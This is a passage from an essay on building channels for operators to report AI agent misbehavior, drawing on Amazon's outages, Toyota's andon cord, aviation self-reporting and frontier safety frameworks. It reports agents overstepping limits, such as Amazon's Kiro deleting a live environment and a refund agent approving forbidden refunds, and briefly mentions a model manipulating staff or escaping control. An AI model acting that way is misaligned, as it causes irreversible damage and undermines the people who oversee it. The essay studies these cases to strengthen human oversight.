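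Employees whose company rents an agent from a vendor face a different obstacle. If a hospital's rented agent starts altering appointment records, the clerk who notices has no contract with the vendor. The hospital holds the contract, and its purchasing or IT department probably manages it. The clerk also may not know whose product made the change, since about three-quarters of the participants' companies in WRITER's survey used three or more AI vendors.

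Confidentiality agreements make this worse, though they usually restrict less than people may assume. An agreement may stop a rater or a hospital from showing records to outsiders, including other customers who use the same agent, but it would rarely stop the rater from telling a supervisor about a problem or the hospital from telling its vendor. Some software licenses also forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. A contractor who isn't sure what an agreement covers, and can't afford a lawyer, may tell nobody, to be safe.

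The evidence for this pressure is weaker than for the others. WRITER surveyed employees and executives, and Movchan's poll covered internal meetings, which many contractors never attend. The public collection of 3,607 incidents shows that some users post about an agent's misbehavior on GitHub, but people under confidentiality agreements would be less likely to post there. The argument about contractors therefore rests mostly on how their contracts work and on the view of Wilkinson and colleagues that low status and isolation make it harder for contractors to speak up.

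### Amazon's outages

Several of these pressures appeared together at Amazon. In July 2025, its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a coding agent called Kiro. In mid-December, a service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours. According to four people familiar with the matter, cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), this happened because engineers had let Kiro make some changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service ran on.

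Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Changes like this one normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't required it. Employees also described another disruption a few months earlier that involved an older AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

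In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the December interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

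Both accounts of the December incident could be true. As Amazon says, a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But a person asked to fix a problem would probably hesitate before deleting a running service, and an agent with that person's permissions may not, so calling AI's involvement a coincidence goes too far. The label "user error" also doesn't explain how the engineer got such broad permissions. If someone else set them, the case would resemble what Elish describes, but only partly, because Amazon didn't name the engineer and the Financial Times reported no punishment.

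After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding such safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with blaming the user. This objection is weak because a second reviewer is also a sensible precaution against ordinary human error.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the other disruption. Amazon first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong internally without disrupting AWS itself, but an employee who had worked on the incident might not recognize it from the rebuttal's description.

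Amazon was also pushing its developers to use these tools. The Financial Times reported that the company had a target for 80% of them to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. By May 2026, some employees were using MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform, for unnecessary tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one of them said, quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*.

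Amazon said that usage figures would not count in performance evaluations, but Tom's Hardware reports that several employees believed managers were watching the data anyway, so the policy may not have reassured them much. HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* reports that the company later dropped the leaderboard, saying that a group of employees had built it and that it was never a formal or approved tool.

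The leaderboard gave staff a reason to give unnecessary tasks to agents that had permission to act in real systems. One employee said of MeshClaw, "The default security posture terrifies me." This is a clear prohibitive message, but it reached the public through the Financial Times, which HCAMag quotes.

The dispute over wording concerns a separate set of outages. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting about them. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards.

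Someone then reportedly removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this report to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions, but a later Fortune article (2026) attributes it to CNBC.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, and denied a report that engineers now needed extra approval for AI-assisted changes.

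If only one incident involved AI, removing the phrase may have corrected a mistake, but if the first draft was right, the edit hid a cause that the engineers at the meeting needed to know about. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the incident records. Amazon weakens its case, though, by calling the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI" in the same statement that describes the AI tool's bad advice. The engineer got the advice from the tool, even if a person reading the old wiki could have made the same mistake.

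The case shows an incentive to use AI and a dispute over who or what was to blame, but it does not prove that Amazon silenced anyone. Somebody felt able to mention AI in the briefing note, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff openly that the site's availability had not been good. The Financial Times reported that some employees had doubts about the push for AI tools, but not whether they had raised them with a manager or how the manager responded.

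Employees who talk to journalists anonymously may still be able to speak freely at work. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Some may have gone to the press because nobody inside would listen. But large companies commonly forbid staff to talk to reporters without permission, so even an employee who argues freely with a manager would have reason to ask a newspaper to leave out their name.

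## How to build a reporting channel for agent problems

Many operators who see an agent misbehave can only mention it in a team chat or tell a busy manager. A company can build a better reporting channel from seven parts, most of them cheap. The channel needs some parts that make speaking up less risky, which should mainly reduce silence, and others that give operators more confidence that reports lead to change, which should mainly increase voice.

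| Part | What it does for the operator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold ("this looked odd" is enough) | Lowers risk, because the operator needn't be right | Good evidence that people wait for proof; the remedy is an inference |
| One-minute form that attaches the log | Saves effort and lowers the risk of a dispute over what happened | Inference |
| Named recipient outside the team | Lowers risk, and raises impact if the recipient can act | Accident investigations, by analogy |
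| Severity levels with deadlines | Raises impact | Analogy with factories and government cables |
| Stop authority | Raises impact, because something changes at once | Decades of factory practice, mostly described in anecdotes |
| Reply to the reporter | Raises impact | The best supported, though by surveys rather than experiments |
| Route to the model's developer | Raises impact when the company can't fix the fault | Inference |

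### The form

The form should accept "this looked odd" as a complete report, because Detert and Edmondson found an unspoken rule against raising a problem without solid data or a solution. A new form may not change that habit quickly. Some operators will probably wait until they have seen colleagues report minor things and get a friendly answer.

Four questions fit into a minute:

- What looked odd?
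- Is it still happening? (Yes, no or don't know.)
- Have you paused the agent?
- What do you think should happen next? (Optional.)

The last question is there because junior people tend to hint. If an operator writes "that cleanup log looks odd" and then adds "take away its delete permission", the reader can't mistake the request for a remark.

The software should attach the log itself, including the agent's instructions, its actions and when it took them, its permissions, and the model version. In the earlier example, the contractor's warning about six false refund messages became an accuracy figure partly because the conversations weren't attached. But logs can contain customers' data, so only the people handling a report should be able to open them. Logs can also show that the operator approved the action, which is one reason to protect people who report their own errors.

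### Who reads it

Each report should go to a named person outside the team responsible for meeting the agent's targets. A team lead who has promised a release by Friday has a reason to dismiss as a glitch what someone in security or quality control would consider a fault. Handling reports also has to be one person's job, which it wasn't when Robbie Miller sent his warning at Uber.

The person who receives reports needs the power to restrict the agent's permissions, and also needs a deputy. Liu and colleagues point out that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere, and that a team that sends every hard case to the same specialist can look well coordinated but be fragile.

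An outsider will know the agent less well than the team that runs it, and will often have to ask that team whether an action was normal. That is fine as long as the team can't close the report itself. A company with ten employees may have no outsider to appoint, in which case an engineer who works on a different product is probably the best choice.

### Severity levels

With deadlines, operators know when to expect an answer and recipients have a reason to provide one. The times below are only examples, and a hospital would want shorter ones.

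| Level | What it covers | First reply from a person | Decision about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Harm that is under way or could start at any moment, such as deleted records or wrong payments | 15 minutes, at any hour | 2 hours |
| Serious | Harm that has stopped but could recur, and near misses | Same working day | 3 working days |
| Odd | Anything that nobody can yet explain | 2 working days | 10 working days |

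The person who receives a report should choose its severity level, because an operator sees only one conversation, while the recipient can see that four other people reported the same thing. Several "odd" reports about one agent in a month should together count as serious, because a single report is easy to dismiss.

A dedicated route can be much faster than an ordinary one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the system's first year. These times cover delivery, not how quickly anyone acted. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated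 message in under ten minutes, and a company could test its reporting channel's urgent level in the same way.

### Toyota's cord

The best-known example of stop authority is the cord on Toyota's assembly lines. Workers who notice a problem pull the cord or, in some plants, press a button. This first calls for help, though people often describe it as stopping the line.

A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes what happens when a worker pulls the cord. A numbered lamp lights up on a large signboard, called an andon, and a supervisor hurries to that station. The line keeps moving until it reaches a "fixed position", the point at which workers complete the current job. This gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and if the line does stop, every station stops between jobs instead of in the middle of one.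 Toyota UK's *Andon* says the line will stop if nobody can resolve the issue in the time available. Even then, the rest of the plant can carry on because there are buffers between sections of the line (Lean Blog, 2024).

Most cord pulls cause little disruption. The consultant Mark Graban watched a Toyota line from a mezzanine and described it on his Lean Blog (2012). Workers pulled the cords almost constantly, and a team leader arrived within seconds. Usually the leader fixed the problem, or confirmed that there wasn't one, before the line had to stop, and Graban saw it stop once.

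John Shook joined Toyota in 1983 and helped train American workers for NUMMI, a California factory that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), Shook recalls that GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really intended to give these workers, who had a terrible reputation, the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that it would give them the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. This difference probably matters to a nervous worker, because an obligation makes stopping the line part of the job rather than a personal choice to interrupt production.

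Shook contrasts this with a plant near Detroit, where in 1995 he watched a worker fit the wrong part to a car. The worker noticed, but the car had already moved on, and there was no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor, whose involvement the worker probably wouldn't have welcomed. The worker did nothing, and Shook says nobody else ever found out.

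### What makes people pull it

Graban argues that pulling the cord causes immediate trouble that is traced to the worker, whereas the harm from a missed defect comes later and isn't traced to anyone in particular. The supervisor's reaction changes this, especially when the worker is wrong, or wrong twice in a row. A supervisor who looks irritated at a false alarm teaches the whole team not to pull the cord.

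A company that gives operators a pause button also needs someone on duty who is free to help when they press it. The Toyota plant that Graban watched had an average of one team leader for every eight workers. But in Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban quotes a 2019 review in which an employee of Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled, wrote that team leaders were normally covering for missing workers and weren't really available to help.

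Job security may also matter, and operators who expect an agent to replace them have no promise of it. Shook reports that immediate supervisors at Toyota had no power to fire workers. When NUMMI's sales fell in the late 1980s, it promised in the workers' contract to cut operating hours and managers' bonuses before laying anyone off.

The most quoted evidence comes from a BBC report cited in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's factory in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at Ford's new truck factory in Dearborn, Michigan. The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) says Ford had prepared by working with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years and creating a team leader role. The role later disappeared after the plant was compared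 unfavorably with a sister plant that managed without it.

These numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites 5,000 pulls a day, a figure from a virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant. That is 25,000 over a five-day week, more than 12 times the BBC's figure. The two counts may come from different years or cover different kinds of call. No plausible counting error would explain Ford's two, but the plants also differed in age, management and labor relations, so we can't attribute the gap to how supervisors reacted.

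Nearly all of these accounts come from people who teach or admire Toyota's methods. NUMMI went from GM's worst quality to its best in a year with the same workers, but the company changed almost everything else at the same time. The cord shows that workers will use their authority to stop the line thousands of times without ruining production, but it is weaker evidence about which surrounding conditions matter most.

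### A pause button for an agent

Operators should be able to report a problem by pressing a button in the window where they already watch the agent, much as Toyota's workers pull a cord. Toyota's workers can easily recognize a problem because they know precisely what a finished job looks like. Operators often don't know what the agent's finished work should look like, so the company should list a few cases in which they must press the button, such as when an agent deletes data that has no backup. In other cases, they may press it whenever they are unsure.

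A pause button is useful against faults that repeat or that an operator sees coming, but it can't prevent the fastest failures. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes how an agent at PocketOS, a car rental software company, deleted a company database in nine seconds. Dealing with that kind of failure requires backups and tighter permissions.

### False alarms and lost output

The real objection to stop authority is that people will stop agents that are working properly, and customers will wait while someone sorts it out. How much this matters depends on what a pause costs. Let r be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm that a pause would then prevent, and K the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile on average if

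r × H > K

Suppose pausing an agent costs $50 in delayed work and prevents $2,000 of harm if the fault is real. Pausing is then worth the cost whenever the probability of a real fault is above 2.5% (50/2,000). At that probability, the company breaks even with 39 false alarms for every real fault. If the only way to pause the agent is to shut down all customer service, at a cost of $1,000, the probability has to be above 50%, and operators will rarely be that sure about something that merely looked odd.

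The solution is therefore to make pauses less disruptive, for example by limiting their scope, rather than to ask operators to be more certain. An operator worried about refunds can suspend the agent's permission to issue them while it keeps answering questions about deliveries. Pauses should also be reversible, with new requests held in a queue for the agent to pick up later. Stopping some tasks midway, such as moving a database, may do more damage than letting the agent finish, so engineers have to choose safe stopping points in advance, much as Toyota chose its fixed positions.

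Operators should be able to pause only the agents they supervise, and wider or longer stops should require someone more senior. But a pause shouldn't expire because nobody has answered, since a manager could then restart the agent by ignoring the warning. Toyota tells visitors to its virtual factory that work won't resume until someone has resolved the problem. Similarly, an agent should stay paused until the person who receives the warning restarts it and records why.

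Some people may abuse the pause button. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that someone could disguise sabotage as concern for safety, and mentions a weaker alternative in which staff can only request a pause. For most company agents, a record of who paused what should be enough to reveal abuse. An operator who often pauses an agent mistakenly but in good faith probably needs a better explanation of what the agent is supposed to do. Paused time should not count against a team's AI usage targets, or operators will have a reason to leave the agent running.

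### The reply, and the route to the developer

After deciding what to do about a report, the recipient should tell the operator what they found and what changed, or why nothing did. An automatic "thank you for your report" isn't enough, because the operator learns nothing from it.

The case for replying to reports rests on the finding that perceived impact is the stronger predictor of whether people speak up. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, notes that some evidence suggests a sense of futility may be more common than fear, and that what happens after people speak up can influence whether they do so again. These studies don't test the effect of replying alone, so it could be smaller than the surveys suggest. Still, replying takes little effort, and few other parts of the channel have as much evidence behind them.

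Ignoring reports may also change who keeps reporting. *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* (2023) proposes that where an organization doesn't hear people or act on what they say, those who want to help it may fall silent, while those with a grievance or a personal interest turn to conflict. The paper doesn't test this theory. If it is right, a manager who ignores reports and later hears only from angry people has helped cause this.

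A short monthly list of faults and fixes, without names, would let operators who have never reported anything see that reporting works.

For faults in the model itself, the recipient should write directly to a named contact at its developer and copy in the product owner, who can withdraw a permission the same day. This cuts the four handovers in the earlier example to two, from contractor to recipient and from recipient to developer. If each person passes on four warnings in five, 64% reach the developer (0.8²) instead of 41% (0.8⁴). The purchase contract should name the contact, set a deadline for the developer's replies and specify which logs the customer may share, because settling these terms during an incident may take longer than the engineering work.

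### A refund agent, hour by hour

Digital Today reports an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

An online shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Its agent handles 40 refund requests an hour, day and night. At 8:00 on Monday, someone adds "Be generous with unhappy customers" to its instructions. The agent then approves four refunds an hour that the policy forbids, averaging $80 each. At 10:00, an operator reading a sample of conversations sees two refunds for purchases made more than 60 days earlier.

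| Time | Good channel | Poor channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mon. 10:00 | The operator suspends refunds only and files "two refunds past 30 days, looked odd". The form attaches both logs. | There is no pause button. The form asks for a cause and supporting evidence, so the operator decides to look for more examples. |
| 10:10 | The recipient on duty replies, marks the report urgent and starts checking the morning's refunds. | The agent keeps approving refunds. |
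| 11:00 | The recipient has found eight bad refunds, all made since the new sentence went in. | The operator asks in the team chat, "Is it meant to do late refunds?" A colleague writes, "I think so." |
| 12:00 | The product owner has rewritten the sentence and tested the agent on the eight cases. The recipient restarts refunds. | The operator has three more examples but still no cause. |
| 14:00 | The agent has worked through the queue. | The operator files the form anyway. It goes to the team lead, whose target is the share of refunds that need no staff. |
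| 16:00 | The operator gets an explanation. The developer gets the logs, because the model let a vague instruction override a clear limit. | The team lead marks the report "monitor" and doesn't reply. |
| Next Mon. 10:00 | | The finance department notices the week's total and has the agent switched off. |

With the good channel, the shop loses $640 on 8 bad refunds of $80 each, and 80 customers wait longer for an answer. With the poor one, the fault runs for 170 hours and produces 680 bad refunds, worth $54,400.

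The size of that gap depends on how soon something else would have caught the fault. If the finance department checked refunds every morning at 10:00, it would find the problem on Tuesday after 104 bad refunds, and the poor channel would cost $8,320.

The operator could also have been wrong. Suppose the shop had extended its returns period for the holidays and forgotten to tell the people who review the agent. The recipient learns this by 10:30 and restarts refunds, after about 20 customers have waited up to half an hour. The operator gets thanks and a copy of the new policy, which the other reviewers presumably needed too.

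### How much work the reports make

If 200 operators each file two reports a month, the company will get 400. Reading and sorting them at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, a little over half of one person's working month. Writing all 400 takes the operators less than seven hours in total if each report takes a minute, but 100 hours if the form takes 15 minutes.

If 5% of the reports are serious, 20 need investigation. Assuming eight hours each, that adds 160 hours and brings the total to 260, or about 1.6 full-time people. If 10% are serious, the investigations alone would take 320 hours.

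Replying quickly to reports may cost more than reading them. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, however few reports arrive. Most companies would have someone on call at night instead, and could limit night cover to agents that can move money or delete data. At Toyota's ratio of one leader to eight workers, 200 operators would need 25 leaders, so a company that spends far less shouldn't promise help within a minute.

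The people who sort reports may also tire and start to skim if 19 in 20 reports turn out not to be serious, as operators do with approval requests. Software can help by grouping reports of the same fault, so that 30 reports become one case with 30 logs. A person should still see the count, because 30 operators noticing the same fault in a morning is a sign of how serious it is.

A company that doesn't have the staff to answer reports about all its agents would do better to open the channel only for the two or three riskiest. If it invited 400 reports and answered only 50, operators would conclude that reporting is pointless.

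### What people may leave out

Adding a reporting channel, even a well-staffed one, may change where operators speak up without getting them to report the most awkward problems. Morrison's 2023 review, as Psych Safety summarizes it, reports that employees with more access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but still withheld what might disturb group harmony.

The finding probably comes from Knoll and Redman (2015), *Does the presence of voice imply the absence of silence?*, which surveyed employees at the UK branch of a multinational technology company. It looked at channels that an employer sets up, such as suggestion schemes and voluntary meetings with managers. Knoll and Redman note that these channels may reduce the fear and resignation that discourage employees from telling a supervisor directly. But employees who spoke up through them could still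 be keeping quiet about other things. Speaking up about some things while keeping quiet about others was more common among employees who felt emotionally attached to the company and less common among those absorbed in their jobs. Perhaps loyal employees keep quiet to protect the company from trouble.

One survey at one branch can't show that the channels caused anyone to hold back. Suggestion schemes also ask for ideas, so we should expect them to get ideas, whereas a form for agent faults asks for problems. Still, operators could filter agent faults in the same way, reporting minor ones and leaving out any that would embarrass someone.

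A low threshold and a short form would do little when operators hesitate because of what they are reporting, rather than the effort of writing it up. Sending reports to someone outside the team should help somewhat. For the most sensitive reports, operators may need a way to hide their names or report to someone outside the company.

### What AI developers promise

Companies that build the most capable models have published their own rules about danger signs in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

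The median score was 20% on governance, the part closest to escalation, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" about important steps such as pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive in charge of risk. A company that copied its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, so most of what is missing already exists somewhere in the industry.

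These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it writes. California law may even encourage vague wording, because the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. That gives developers a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will".

The process under these frameworks also starts with a test result rather than a person's unease. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the frameworks generally rely on "tripwire" capabilities, which trigger a response such as telling an internal governance body or halting deployment. Some also schedule tests by effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. As of September 2025, OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Relying on tests makes sense for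 dangers the developer has anticipated, but it would do little for an employee who notices something that no test measures, as OpenAI's expert testers did with GPT-4o.

### A dissent channel for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a reporting channel that starts when a person raises a concern. It is designed for a possible future in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work). The design draws on expert interviews and existing government practice, but nobody has tried it.

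Technical staff, including contractors, could report safety concerns through a channel that has to resolve them. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes this from channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement and barely oblige them to respond. The model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's objection and the employee can appeal. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AGI project, staff could also stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case. This would address the fear of retaliation, which has often kept people from using existing dissent channels even though most agencies forbid retaliation.

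Staff at any level could also halt a training run, the process that produces a model, if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. A designated colleague would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board.

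Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota as a precedent but describes the cord as stopping production automatically. The actual cord gives a team leader time to look before the line stops, which is one reason workers can pull it so often. An immediate halt is easier to defend when the feared harm is a dangerous model escaping human control. But it would also make people more reluctant to act on a hunch, so the project might still need a milder option for things that merely look odd.

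The everyday channel can't use a panel like this one, because three people spending two hours on each of 400 reports would need 2,400 hours a month. But it can still offer an appeal, in which an operator who disagrees when the recipient closes a serious report could ask for a second reading by someone who had no part in the first.

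## Protecting people who report their own part in an error

Operators who approved an agent's mistake, or gave the agent too much access, have a reason not to report it. But the company needs to hear from them, because they may be the only people who know what happened. American aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years by letting people report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them.

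### How pilots report themselves

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

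The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and penalizes US pilots, responded by creating a confidential reporting program. The FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and takes reports from anyone, including pilots, flight attendants and mechanics.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA staff may use to phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back without keeping a copy, and delete anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports, and it can't use them to penalize anyone unless they concern a crime or an accident. The FAA says NASA has never breached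 this confidentiality.

The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, for example from radar. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
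- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip provides the proof. The program doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still on them. The waiver also doesn't apply to air traffic controllers who have their own program.

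In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the system. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, so Accascina heard permission to enter a busy airspace when the controller had said to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day.

Reporting a mistake like this to NASA does not make the FAA any more likely to find out about it, and it protects the pilot if the FAA does. A pilot therefore has little to lose except the time it takes to fill in the form, which probably explains much of the volume of reports. NASA received 9,881 reports in April 2026, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, according to its newsletter *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). According to the newsletter's anniversary issue, the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, and the system has received over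 2.3 million reports since it began.

### Error, habit and recklessness

A company can't waive every penalty, because some people deserve one. "Just culture" usually means a policy that protects people who make honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless conduct. The psychologist James Reason helped popularize the idea in the 1990s. A version that the engineer and lawyer David Marx promoted in American hospitals distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

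An honest error is a slip or a misunderstanding, and the manager should console the person and fix whatever made the mistake easy. A risky habit is a shortcut someone takes on purpose because they think it is justified or no longer see the danger. The manager should coach that person and remove the reasons for the shortcut. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, and it can justify discipline.

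The same action by an operator can be any of the three, as these invented examples show:

| What the operator did | Honest error | Risky habit | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved an unread request | Clicked "approve" in the wrong window | Approves by default, because nearly every request is harmless | Saw a warning about live customer records and approved anyway to finish early |
| Granted more access than allowed | Chose the wrong setting from a confusing menu | Gave the agent full access, as the whole team does, because narrower settings keep failing | Asked the security team for permission, was refused and granted the access anyway |
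| Switched off a safeguard | Thought this was the test system | Switched it off because it kept blocking legitimate work, and left it off | Knew that nothing else protected the live data, and switched it off to meet a deadline |

Approving an unread request is usually a risky habit. James Reason recommended asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers let a dangerous command through, so a company that disciplines one operator for this is mostly punishing bad luck and would do better to cut the number of requests.

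Excess access is harder to judge without knowing what the operator understood. Amazon called its December outage "user error", but we can't tell from that which column of the table the engineer belongs in. Switching off a safeguard looks worse, since somebody installed it for a reason. But if half the team does it every week and the team lead knows, the company should fix the safeguard before it disciplines anyone.

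Just culture protects more conduct than the FAA's waiver, which covers only inadvertent violations. An operator who approves requests by default does so deliberately, though without meaning harm, so a company that copied the FAA's wording could exclude one of the most common behaviors operators have to report. The five-year condition would also be too strict for someone who handles hundreds of approvals a day and may make a minor mistake every month. A better rule would also protect operators who report risky habits, and withdraw the protection only if they continue after being coached.

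### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it lies. Whether an action was honest or reckless is a manager's judgment, made after the outcome is known, and the manager may have set the deadline that led to the shortcut. Calling this a just culture makes it sound fairer but leaves the manager with the same power to blame as before.

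The table above tends to support Dekker. Its columns differ mainly in what the operator knew or intended, which a manager has to guess. Knowing the outcome makes the guess worse. If two operators approve the same kind of request without reading it, the one whose agent deletes a customer's records will seem more careless than the one whose agent deletes nothing.

Defenders of just culture can reply that a company still has the power to blame people after it stops drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Somebody still decides who gets promoted and whose contract to renew, but operators have no stated criteria to appeal to. Some conduct, such as sabotage, also needs a response. I find these convincing reasons to keep a line, but they don't justify letting the operator's manager draw it.

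A company can limit that power by writing down the conditions for immunity in advance, as the FAA does. The FAA's rules only partly meet Dekker's objection, because the FAA still decides what counts as inadvertent, but the deadline and the five-year condition leave it much less to interpret. A company can also leave the decision to a small panel that includes another operator and nobody responsible for the agent's targets. The panel can read an account of what the operator did and decide before learning the outcome, including whether the agent caused any damage.

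### What hospitals learned about collecting reports

Immunity can encourage people to report errors, but the reports don't make anyone safer unless somebody acts on them. Immunity also won't prompt a report from someone who doesn't think the event needs reporting. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department examined cases in which hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, had been harmed. Staff had reported only about 14% of the cases to their hospitals' incident reporting systems. In most of the others, they hadn't thought of the event as something to report.

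In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reporting systems changed how hospitals worked, but little evidence that patients became safer. There may be a benefit that these studies couldn't detect, because hospitals change many things at once.

Carl Macrae, a psychologist who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals misunderstood what they were copying from aviation. They put too much effort into collecting large numbers of reports, and too little into investigating them and changing how people work.

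NASA is more selective. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. In April 2026, NASA sent 52 safety alerts, about one for every 190 reports it received. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but the recipients of its alerts often can. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

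Even so, nobody has measured how many accidents ASRS prevents, and NASA calls the number unknowable. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons. The evidence that ASRS gets people to report their own mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces accidents. A company with a limited budget should probably hire someone to investigate reports before it advertises immunity.

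### What carries over to AI

NASA can hide a pilot's name from the FAA, but an employer can usually find an operator's name in its own logs. Deleting the name from a report about a refund agent does little to protect the operator if only one person was supervising the agent that night. Investigators need those same logs to find out what happened. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compares the software that connects a model to its tools to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does.

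Inside a company, then, protection has to come mostly from a promise not to punish, which operators have to believe. Take the engineer who had approved the agent's edits, for whom reporting had an expected benefit of 5 points, an expected loss of 3 from annoying the director and another 3 from a possible reprimand. If w is the probability that the company keeps its promise of immunity, reporting is worth

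5 − 3 − 3 × (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Even if nobody would otherwise discover the approval, the engineer gains by reporting once w is above one third. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a promise can work before people fully trust it, and how much a company can lose by breaking it once if everyone on the team hears about it.

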